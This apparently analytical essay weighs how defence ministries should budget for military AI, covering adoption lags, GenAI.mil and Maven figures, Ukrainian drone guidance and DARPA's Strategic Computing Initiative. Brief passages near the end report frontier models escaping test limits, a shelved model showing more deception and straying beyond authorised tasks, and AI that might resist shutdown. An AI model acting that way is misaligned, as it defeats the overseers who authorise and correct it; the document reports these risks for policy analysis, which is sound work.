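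The theory explains some of the differences between AI tools well. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of their targets. He said that when AI steered the last few hundred metres, the rate was above 80 per cent, and operators needed only about 30 minutes of training. The theory predicts that such a tool will spread quickly because it is cheap and requires little change.

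CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, which found that about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. To gain the full benefit of Maven, an army would have to move or retrain most of the people in such a cell and change the careers that lead there. Horowitz's theory predicts that large, old organisations will find this hard. Brookings likewise lists a risk-averse culture among the causes of slow AI adoption across the US government, alongside shortages of skilled staff, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust (Fortune (2026)).

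Horowitz's theory is harder to apply to AI as a whole. He developed it for innovations with a recognisable form, such as carrier warfare, whereas AI has hundreds of uses and changes every few months. He told Schneider that AI is a general-purpose technology, "not a specific widget". A planner can still use the theory by rating each use of AI separately for its cost and the organisational change it requires.

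In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which are useful almost everywhere, as electricity is, favour the states that spread them most widely. These may not be the states that invent them or dominate the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools through many industries, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

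For a defence ministry, this suggests that the number of units able to use a good model matters more than owning the best one. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government adopts them slowly, and that China may make them later but adopt them faster. Military bureaucracy can't be the whole explanation for slow adoption, because civilian organisations are slow too. Fortune cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 19.5 per cent of American companies were using AI in May 2026.

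But Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, while a war may be over in weeks and a single use of AI could decide it. If AI made submarines easy to find, a navy's skill in using chatbots for office work would not make up for that. The theory also depends on a supply of human engineers, and advanced AI might do some of their work.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls and then rises after an organisation adopts a general-purpose technology. The benefits come late because the organisation must also invest in things that don't appear as output, such as new procedures, clean data and trained people. Suppose an intelligence unit takes 20 of its 100 analysts off their normal work to prepare its data for AI. It produces about a fifth fewer reports, and the tool looks like a failure.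 Later, all 100 analysts use the prepared data and produce far more than before.

Factory electrification, with its delay of two to four decades, is the usual example of slow adoption. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the work. Stanley has noticed something similar at the Pentagon, where the most successful organisations have changed how they operate, while the others have automated what they already did.

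The comparison probably exaggerates the delay for software, which doesn't require a new building. It may be about right for AI in ships, which stay in service for decades. It also omits that slow factories lost out to competitors, whereas an armed force may not discover how far behind it is until it fights.

The J-curve implies that adoption-led planners might cut a programme too early, while it is at the bottom of the curve. But a project that will never work looks the same at that stage, so planners could also use the J-curve to excuse almost any poor result. A ministry that uses it to justify continuing a programme should decide beforehand what has to improve, and by when.

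### Counting users

American officials usually measure adoption by the number of users, and on that measure GenAI.mil has done remarkably well. But the numbers they gave in 2026 don't fit together:

- In May the portal had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts since December, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).
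- In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)).
- On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).
- Two days later came a report of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

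The May figures work out at about 44 prompts per user, or roughly two a week for someone who had used the portal since it opened more than five months earlier. Someone entering one prompt each working day would have reached that total in about two months. Many people joined later, so their weekly rate would have been higher, but Mazol's half a million is still a more believable figure for daily use than Michael's 1.5 million. The figure of 2 million in one week could be right only if use jumped suddenly or officials were counting differently.

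The reported growth also depends on the baseline. Michael and Mazol both compared their totals with 80,000 AI users, which makes 1.7 million a twenty-one-fold increase. But NIPRGPT alone had attracted 700,000 users before the Pentagon closed it in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, and 1.7 million is less than two and a half times that number.

Most of the work is clerical. Michael's examples were writing job descriptions and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he said took five hours instead of 200. Saving time like that is valuable, but it is little evidence of greater fighting power, and officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon have said they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. Training also lags well behind use. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for a course, about one for every thirty users, and there was a waiting list.

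The Pentagon has made the use of GenAI.mil mandatory, so rising use partly reflects compliance with that order. Scharre described to Rodriguez an extreme case of what can go wrong when an organisation rewards activity. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system to predict an American surprise attack from intelligence reports. KGB officers were judged by how much they submitted, so they filled it with worthless data. An army that ranked its units by the number of prompts they sent could similarly encourage them to send useless ones.

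Maven's numbers are more informative because its users work on intelligence and operations. The number of users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It doubled about every seven months, close to the six months Palantir claims. On 1 October the Marine Corps widened access further under a broader licence (Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

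Even so, the comparison between 20 people and 2,000 is better evidence of Maven's value than any count of user accounts, though it compares an exercise with a real war. The count of 1,000 targets struck in Iran is also an incomplete measure, since it doesn't show whether they were the right targets. A ministry could learn more by giving similar units the same exercise with and without the tool, and recording their speed, mistakes and how they cope when the network fails.

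User counts can also hide how little AI has changed military operations. IBM's *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era* reports a January 2026 survey of 600 chief information and technology officers in defence organisations across 34 countries. Only 10 per cent described their organisations as extremely successful in adopting AI, and in areas such as logistics and command, most organisations were still evaluating or piloting it. About half of their data was potentially useful for AI, but their AI systems used only a tenth.

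In IBM's survey, fewer than a third of the respondents' systems were ready for AI, and this readiness predicted adoption better than anything else in the survey. IBM concludes that unprepared systems are the main obstacle, but this calls for some caution because the company sells AI and the modernisation of old computer systems. The speed of acquisition didn't separate leaders from laggards, but it may still matter. If nearly every organisation buys slowly, comparing them will reveal little about the effect of buying faster. More than 60 per cent of respondents wanted acquisition to be at least twice as fast.

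Auditors have found similar problems in the project that Maven now supports, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. According to CSIS's summary of an April 2025 GAO report, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the project and wasn't tracking progress towards specific goals. The services were duplicating one another's work, data rules were restrictive, and people knew too little about what others had learned from experiments.

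### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

All these delays date from a period when people did most of the work of adopting AI. Advanced AI might write the connecting software, convert the data, run the tests and draft the paperwork. If it did, past delays would be a poor guide to how long armed forces would take to adopt it.

There are early signs of this. The Pentagon is trying out AI to speed up security approvals and to draft contracts. Stanley says about 90 per cent of contract language is standard. Pentagon staff have also used GenAI.mil to make more than 100,000 AI agents for particular tasks. But Stanley gave no figures for time saved on approvals, and the 18-month estimate comes from the same talk in which he described the trials.

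How much AI would shorten the lag depends on how much of the lag it can work on. If AI makes a share *s* of the lag *k* times faster, a lag of *L* years becomes *L* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). For example, if half of an eight-year lag is spent on software, data and paperwork, and AI did that half ten times faster, the lag would fall to 4.4 years. Even infinitely fast AI would leave four years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the shares.

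Funding and approval would probably remain slow, because Congress has to vote the money and an official has to accept responsibility for letting a system onto a network. AI can prepare the evidence for that official in an hour, but the official still has to decide whether to believe evidence written by an AI. More capable models may need longer checks, because the National Security Agency must also consider whether a model could escape its environment. If AI makes it easy to produce new tools, more of them will be waiting for approval.

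Commanders also need time to trust AI. They learn when to rely on a system by seeing it succeed and fail in realistic conditions, and an army can hold only so many large exercises in a year. Simulations would help with tasks they reproduce well, but less with an enemy's surprise attack, because there is little data to test them against.

Hardware is already a constraint. "We don't have the capacity", Stanley said in September, referring to the computing power needed to run AI across the department. Secret work makes the shortage worse because it needs computers cut off from other networks, which the Pentagon can't simply rent from an ordinary commercial cloud. AI may design a data centre faster, but people still have to build it and connect it to the grid.

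AI could reduce or increase the training that armed forces need. The Ukrainian guidance system reduced the skill an operator needed, and more capable AI might do the same for planners and analysts. But their commanders would then have to learn when to overrule the AI, which may be harder than learning to use it.

War can shorten several of these steps at once, as Ukraine's experience suggests, because leaders accept risks they would refuse in peacetime and units quickly learn what works. This helps a country little if the war is short or its opponent made the same changes before the fighting started.

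## The case for following present capability and against putting AI first

The war in Ukraine has sped up AI adoption and produced some of the best evidence about which AI systems work in combat. That evidence is the main support for adoption-led budgeting, because a ministry can see whether a system works only after someone has built it.

### What Ukraine has shown

The clearest figures are for small attack drones that a pilot flies through video goggles. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives. AI guidance recognises the target in the drone's camera picture and steers the last stretch without the link. Some systems can now do this from two kilometres away, beyond the reach of a local jammer.

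Joshi also told Schneider that, without AI, average pilots hit 15 to 20 per cent of their targets and elite pilots hit up to 70 or 75 per cent after a great deal of training, while drones with AI guidance hit more than 80 per cent. The value of guidance therefore depends on who would otherwise be flying. An average pilot uses five to seven drones per hit, compared with about 1.25 with guidance, so an army of average pilots should be willing to pay at least four times as much for a guided drone. An elite unit should pay only about 7 to 14 per cent more. Joshi thought the savings in training mattered a lot for Europe's armies, which have shrunk and have no reserves to replace lost operators.

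Fighting also produces data that can improve the next version of a system. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a joint investigation by three news organisations into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited.

The hit rates are much weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Joshi was relying on what operators had told him and what he had seen of the companies' systems, and nobody made sure that the two groups of drones attacked similar targets through similar jamming. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. Russian forces could lower the hit rate with better camouflage and decoys.

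Planners have even less evidence about AI-assisted targeting. American commands have helped Ukraine combine Russian phone records, radio signals and satellite images into a single picture for commanders. Joshi suggested looking to this kind of decision support for transformative uses of AI, but he gave no figure for its effect and said it was difficult to define. A ministry that funded only what it could measure would probably spend too much on drones and too little on targeting.

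A ministry that insists on combat evidence can also start too late. Horowitz said in the same interview that the case for using autonomy to overcome jamming had been obvious for decades, but had stayed theoretical until a large conventional war. A ministry that waited for proof would have started work only after the war began. Combat evidence is therefore an excellent basis for choosing which drones to buy this year, but a poor one for deciding what a ship will need in 2040.

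### Munitions, training and maintenance

A war may come before advanced AI does. The armed forces would then fight with the missiles they had stockpiled and the crews they had trained, and money spent on a distant AI project would have contributed nothing. AI can even make a shortage of weapons worse, since every strike that Maven helped American forces carry out in Iran used up munitions.

The strength of this argument depends on lead time. If the chance of war is *h* each year, a project with a lead time of *L* years has a 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L* chance of delivering nothing before war starts. At an illustrative 3 per cent a year, that chance is 26 per cent for a ten-year project and less than 1 per cent for a 90-day trial. At 10 per cent a year, it rises to about 65 per cent for the ten-year project. Planners who expect war soon should therefore be much more reluctant to fund long AI projects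 than short ones. Munitions also take time to make, so the fair comparison is between their lead time and the AI project's.

The usual reply is that AI spending is too small to have caused munitions shortages. Excluding drones and other hardware, AI made up only 0.14 per cent of the American defence budget request for fiscal 2026, and attack drones are munitions. On Joshi's figures, 1,000 guided drones would score about as many hits as 4,000 to 5,300 unguided ones flown by average pilots. Cutting the guidance to buy more drones would therefore reduce an army's firepower unless the guidance were very expensive.

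This reply works for the present budget, but not for a policy of putting AI first. At 10 per cent of the American request, AI would cost about $100 billion a year, and the Pentagon would have to cut major programmes to pay for it. Even small AI projects can do harm if they use scarce resources. Units often buy AI tools from the operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for spare parts and exercises. Skilled people are scarce too, and a year spent preparing data for AI takes an analyst away from watching an adversary.

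### Letting companies pay

A ministry may also be able to wait while companies pay for the research. Bego (2026), in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, puts large American technology companies' investment in data centres, computing and other infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025. That is about 22 times the Pentagon's whole AI and autonomy request for fiscal 2026, and more than 200 times the software part of that request. Another billion dollars from a defence ministry would hardly change when advanced AI arrives. The ministry could instead pay for access once a company had built the model, sharing the cost of development with millions of other customers.

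Early purchases also age quickly. Bego warns that an assessment of the state of AI can be obsolete within months or even weeks, and a purchase based on it will not last much longer. Buying first does not secure a long lead over other countries either. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Tkeshelashvili and Verma's team cite a later figure of about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. The two figures may come from different tests, but in both cases the gap narrowed faster than most ministries can complete a purchase.

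But companies only pay for what they expect to sell. They will build better general models without a ministry's help, but they won't clean its data or approve its networks for classified work. Even ChatGPT, an existing product, took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil. A ministry that waits for a better model before starting this work will get the model late, even if it has become cheap by then.

Private investors could also stop funding AI. Bego describes investors' growing doubts about whether spending on frontier AI will pay off. A crash might help late buyers by shifting attention to cheaper, openly available models, but it would also slow the research they were counting on. Governments might then come under pressure to support the industry with taxpayers' money for strategic reasons.

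Waiting is also safer if a ministry can tell when to stop. Tkeshelashvili and Verma's team surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former American officials, and asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AI system with human-level abilities in all domains. Thirty-nine per cent were confident that they would, and the same share were sceptical. The risk of waiting also depends on how much worse it is to be late than early, which is the central question for those who want to invest ahead.

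### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Some technologies don't arrive on time no matter who pays. The best-known military example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to create machine intelligence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

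The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for large advances, and that connecting the three would produce intelligent machines. The politics were favourable because President Reagan was raising defence spending and Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer programme aimed at leadership in AI. Many in Congress found the Japanese threat more alarming than the Soviet one.

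Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan of October 1983 also promised applications with a timetable. The applications were a driverless vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* describes how the planners chose projects that matched the abilities they expected AI to have and would intrigue the armed services. DARPA said in its programme document that the applications would "exert a strong pull on the overall technology". The timetable therefore depended on breakthroughs not yet made.

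Kahn and Cooper never settled their differences, and both left in 1985. Over its life the programme went through at least eight attempts at a management scheme. Its biggest technical problem was software. The planners had expected progress in expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, to produce general-purpose abilities. Programs written for a specific job worked, and some went into military and commercial use, but the general abilities never came.

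Computers, meanwhile, became much faster. DARPA backed machines that ran huge numbers of processors at once, especially those made by Thinking Machines. Most AI problems of the time had to be solved one step after another, so the extra processors helped little. Stephen Squires, the last of the original managers, eventually gave up on machine intelligence and pursued speed for its own sake. In May 1993 GAO criticised DARPA for "overemphasizing hardware" while the software was still primitive. The programme ended quietly on 30 June. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a little over a year later.

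Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA commissioned their history, later withdrew its funding and never gave them complete access to its records. The programme helped convince a sceptical industry that massively parallel computers had a future, and its managers continued the work in a government effort on high-performance computing. Today's AI also runs on parallel hardware, though the chips descend mainly from those made for video games. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in the 2000s with a series of prize races that helped create the self-driving car industry.

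John Alic, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* (2003), thought it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and the programme had ended only ten years earlier. But Alic also found few civilian spin-offs. He noted that 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' parallel computers had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors, so government money had sustained the product without creating a market for it.

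For a sceptic, the programme is a warning against budgeting by forecast. A capable, well-funded agency acted on a forecast that much of its research community shared, and the forecast was wrong by decades. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the same book, suggests that the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable because the attempt came too early, in which case better management would not have saved the programme.

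However, one programme can't show that early bets usually fail. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. But the web runs on the internet, which grew out of the ARPANET, and the same DARPA office funded the ARPANET. Few people other than its users had heard of that network for most of its first three decades. A fair test would count all of DARPA's early bets, including the very successful ones.

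The comparison with today is also imperfect, because Kahn had no general-purpose AI software to build on, whereas a ministry can now rent a model that writes reports and code. The warning applies best to purchases that need a further breakthrough by a particular date. Britain's autonomous fighter jet is more like the pilot's associate than an office chatbot is. The British plan at least calls for a demonstrator first, so the ministry could stop before it buys a squadron.

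### When organisations set the pace

DARPA's managers had plans for using AI that didn't exist. Armed forces now have the opposite problem, because the models exist but units can't absorb them quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this is true of society in general. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on technical progress. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years.

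Two of them had made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Mistakes are dangerous in much of what armed forces do.

A budget should go towards shortening whichever delay will end last. Suppose a powerful model will arrive in 2030, but a force's data, networks and staff won't be ready for it until 2034. Spending money to bring the model forward to 2028 would gain the force nothing, while spending the same money to make the force ready by 2032 would gain it two years. The better investment is then in absorptive capacity, meaning the people, data, networks, rules and testing that let an organisation put new technology to use.

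Many practitioners in the survey held a similar view. When asked what would help or hinder the US military's use of AI, they most often mentioned people who understand it. Many saw the lack of shared, secure data as a bigger constraint than computing power, and slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on constraints. One respondent wrote that the military with "the highest learning rate" would win even if its AI were slightly worse. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the delays Maven and GenAI.mil had.

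The argument is weaker for some uses of AI. A drone operator can learn AI guidance in half an hour, so adopting it takes little organisational change. Kapoor and his co-authors themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Planning a campaign is also open-ended, but finding a flaw in an enemy's software is easy to check because the attack either works or doesn't. AI may therefore improve faster at cyberattack than at campaign planning, and a country's slow bureaucracy doesn't protect it from attackers who aren't held back by one.

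Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who find a bottleneck and stop there. In their medical example, the next step is to ask whether drug testing can be made faster. A defence planner who followed them would spend less on getting models early and more on removing the obstacles to using them, and would start on the obstacles now.

### The dangers of haste

An armed force that hurries to adopt AI may end up with systems that make it less safe. A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is one of the few sources on how worried American officials are. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' recommendations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were current or former US government employees. The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human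 control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

That median deserves caution. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was not representative and may overrepresent people with a particular interest in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

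The phrase "outside human control" is ambiguous as well. It could describe an AI agent that briefly escapes a test environment, or machines that people can never switch off again. The milder event has already happened. In July and August 2026, reports emerged of several incidents in which frontier models had broken through their limits and acted against real computer systems. A respondent thinking of such incidents should have answered close to 100 per cent, while one thinking of a permanent loss of control might have answered far lower. This may partly explain why the answers clustered at both extremes.

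The report's foreword also says that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. A catastrophe here meant one that AI causes before 2050 and that kills more than 10 million people. The majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample, and about nine of them put the risk and the acceptable level in the same range.

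Even if the true level of concern is lower, a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its users intend, would be especially dangerous in a weapon. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These faults might produce a false report in an office assistant, but in software that attacks computer networks they could extend an operation to targets that no commander had approved.

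The case is also some evidence that caution needn't cause much delay. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But a ministry can't always rely on its supplier's tests, and several respondents said the US government had no independent capacity to check AI systems. Pentagon leaders have sounded less worried. In their January 2026 strategy, they treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", and Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that in September a senior official pushed back against growing fears about AI.

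Spending early can also encourage a race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of a lasting lead that they won't get, because rivals catch up within months. If every country does this, they all end up with more dangerous AI and none stays ahead for long. More than half of the survey's respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk.

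Horowitz told Schneider that a country about to lose the race was very unlikely to attack first, though some people fear it might. The attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line and that coming second is worthless, and know exactly what to hit and when. A leader who doubted any of this would probably try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power.

Abiri argues against deregulation rather than spending. A ministry can pay for AI early and still test it thoroughly, and some early spending, such as on testing, makes haste less dangerous. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a short war. Abiri's argument is strongest against budgets that reward fast deployment, or that are presented as part of a race an adversary will feel obliged to join.

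Haste can also leave a ministry dependent on a few suppliers. The Pentagon had trouble replacing Claude after its contract talks with Anthropic broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Some survey respondents worried that officials without technical knowledge would rely on companies' own claims and pay exorbitant prices. For ministries outside the United States and China, a foreign government may also control the supplier. Bego recommends that companies regularly rehearse a sudden loss of their technology suppliers, and ministries could do the same.

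Waiting doesn't solve this problem, though. A ministry that buys nothing until the technology is mature will have no staff who can judge it, and will probably face the same few suppliers. It would do better to start early with small contracts, keep the right to change models, and pay for its own testers.

### Which purchases the arguments rule out

Only the opportunity-cost argument applies to all early AI spending, because any sum could have bought something else. AI projects can still go ahead under this argument if they are worth more than what the money would otherwise buy. If war is likely within two years, few projects with a ten-year lead time will meet that standard, but a tool that works in 90 days might. The demand for evidence would rule out all spending ahead of demonstrated capability if planners applied it strictly, but they can fund a project in stages and ask for a demonstration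 before each large commitment.

The other arguments oppose some purchases and support others:

| Argument | Purchases it opposes | Early spending it allows or supports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for frontier research | Training general models; buying computers long before they are needed | Preparing secret networks and data, which companies won't do unasked |
| Strategic Computing | Large programmes that need a breakthrough by a set date | Research with several possible uses and no promised product |
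| Organisations change slowly | Models that units aren't ready to use | Training, data and faster approvals |
| Haste is dangerous | Weapons that act without human approval; long contracts with a single supplier | Independent testing; the ability to switch models |

The survey's respondents drew similar distinctions. Only 2 per cent saw no significant opportunity for AI in the US military, and 73 per cent chose cyber defence as one of the best opportunities. But 96 per cent wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 per cent supported a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorisation.

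Most of these objections would not rule out small-scale research on finding submarines with AI. Companies have little reason to do this research for civilian customers, so a navy that waited for them might wait indefinitely. But radio waves barely penetrate water and acoustic links are clumsy, as Joshi pointed out, so a network of uncrewed sensors would have to solve a physics problem as well as an AI one. The experience of Strategic Computing should make a navy very reluctant to order a complete detection network for 2035. It could instead fund several competing experiments without reducing its stock of torpedoes much, and commit more money only if one of them tracked a quiet submarine.

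## The case for investing ahead of present capability

A few experiments on submarine detection would cost a navy little, and even a sceptic might pay for them. People who favour investing ahead want ministries to do much more before today's AI justifies it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Military preparation takes years.
2. Advanced AI may arrive within those years.
3. Being late costs more than being early.
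4. A force's current use of AI does not reveal when the need will come.

If all four claims are true, a ministry that waits until present systems have proved effective will probably start too late. The claim about costs is the hardest to test, and it largely determines how much a ministry should spend.

### Lead times and service lives

The evidence that preparation takes years is strong for equipment and weaker for software. Major American weapon programmes take more than twelve years on average, while a software trial can take 90 days. Advanced AI might shorten weapon programmes, but Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that much of the delay would remain. An AI might design a missile quickly, but people would still have to make the materials in a laboratory, fire the missile on a test range and convert a factory to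 build it. A country with too few ranges and factories would have more designs than it could test or build.

Governments have prepared for a technology well before anyone could use it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes. Pruet and colleagues recount that the US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements about two decades later, when nobody had yet built a machine that could run the attack. The agency could not safely wait for such a machine, because organisations need many years to change their codes and an adversary can store secret messages now and decrypt them later. An adoption-led planner would have had no figures to justify this work.

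Advanced AI is less certain to arrive during a programme's lead time. A major programme proposed today would deliver around 2040, and the expert forecasts adjusted earlier give AGI only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. But ships and aircraft stay in service for decades. A ship that enters service in 2040 and lasts 30 years will still be at sea in 2065, by which time the same forecasts put the chance at about 60 per cent. Planners should therefore add the service life of expensive platforms to the lead time.

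Pruet and colleagues go further, saying that much of the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. The adjusted expert forecasts don't support so narrow a range, since they leave about a 40 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2065 or never.

### What current use can reveal

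Adoption figures are a poor guide to when a ministry will need advanced AI, because they cover only the systems a force already has, not what its adversaries are doing or what companies have yet to release. Tests of capability are more useful. METR's time horizons, for example, show AI getting steadily better at programming from 2019 onwards, although METR first published them in 2025 and calculated the earlier figures retrospectively.

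Steady progress on tests can still produce a sudden military change. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps in military planning. Suppose an enemy leaves a supply route open, and using it looks sensible until the seventh decision, when the convoy is cut off. An AI that can reliably plan six decisions ahead will take the route, and one that can plan seven ahead will avoid it. This small improvement would decide whether the trap works, although earlier versions of the AI would have shown no sign of the change. The example is theoretical, and real campaigns contain traps that close after different numbers of decisions, which would make the change more gradual.

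Governments may also fail to act on warnings. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This weakens the case for waiting, because a ministry that plans to react quickly may not do so.

### OpenAI's submarine example

For their paper on AI and international security, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, including Horowitz and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. None was confident they could predict how AI would affect security. If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster from 2030, as in the paper's submarine example, by 2040 it would reach the level planners would otherwise expect in 2130, fifty years after the Columbia-class submarines are due to retire.

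The argument also holds for increases smaller than tenfold. If sensing advances *f* times faster from 2030, then in the year 2030 + 50/*f* it reaches the level otherwise expected around 2080, when the boats retire. A tenfold increase brings that date forward to 2035. Even a doubling brings it forward to 2055, when the boats should still have 25 years of service left.

The argument itself is simple. Navies design ships for rates of scientific progress they have seen before, and a higher rate could make a ship obsolete decades early. Whether it applies to submarines depends on four assumptions:

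- AI speeds up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from flawed theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 favour the optimists, but mathematicians don't need sea trials.
- The speed-up extends to undersea sensing. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they would be much easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI shows promise in the search for suitable materials, but when the paper came out in February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.
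- Finding submarines becomes easier faster than hiding them. The same advances could produce quieter boats and better decoys.
- An adversary builds enough sensors to cover the areas where the boats patrol.

If a planner gave each assumption an even chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 6 per cent. They aren't independent, because an AI that greatly speeds up science would probably make several of them more likely to hold. Even 6 per cent would be alarming for a country that relies on its submarines to deter a nuclear attack.

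OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in the paper's suggestion to track "National Inference Compute", a measure of how quickly a country's computers can produce AI output. A government seeking a higher score would buy more of what AI companies sell. But Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong path. The spending they call urgent is for large studies of how much AI speeds up science, which would cost far less than a new fleet.

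### Five problems and what money can do about them

Early in 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five national security problems that AGI might cause. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, all as good as those in the top 1 per cent. A defence budget can help much more with some of these five problems than with others.

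The most dramatic possibility is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back. A ministry can make such an attack less likely to succeed by paying for separate networks, backup communications and manual controls. It can also look for the weapon itself. In the spoken version of the testimony, Mitre urged the government to give military operators advanced models, enough computing power and suitable networks so that they could experiment.

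Fairly simple precautions may be enough to protect nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI would make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender can use decoys, move forces unpredictably and keep systems off networks, while the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. But armed forces have to pay for these precautions and keep practising them.

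AGI could also cause a systemic shift in how wars are fought. It might favour searching over hiding, large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or local commanders over central headquarters. Nobody knows which, so a ministry takes a large risk if it designs its whole fleet around one answer. It can instead keep a mix of forces and fund units to experiment. Mitre says military history suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. Danzig made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a force that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Advocates and opponents of early investment largely agree that this problem calls for money for people, data and testing.

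Defence ministries can do less about what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", AI that helps non-experts make dangerous weapons. They can protect their own troops and networks, and military laboratories can help identify a new disease. But health ministries are responsible for most of the detection and control of an outbreak, so an extra pound may do more good in their budgets.

An AI might also act independently, pursue aims that its makers didn't intend and resist being switched off. A ministry can fund independent testing, monitoring of its own AI agents and ways to shut them down. It also has to avoid making the problem worse by giving poorly tested agents access to weapons or secret networks in the hope of being ready early.

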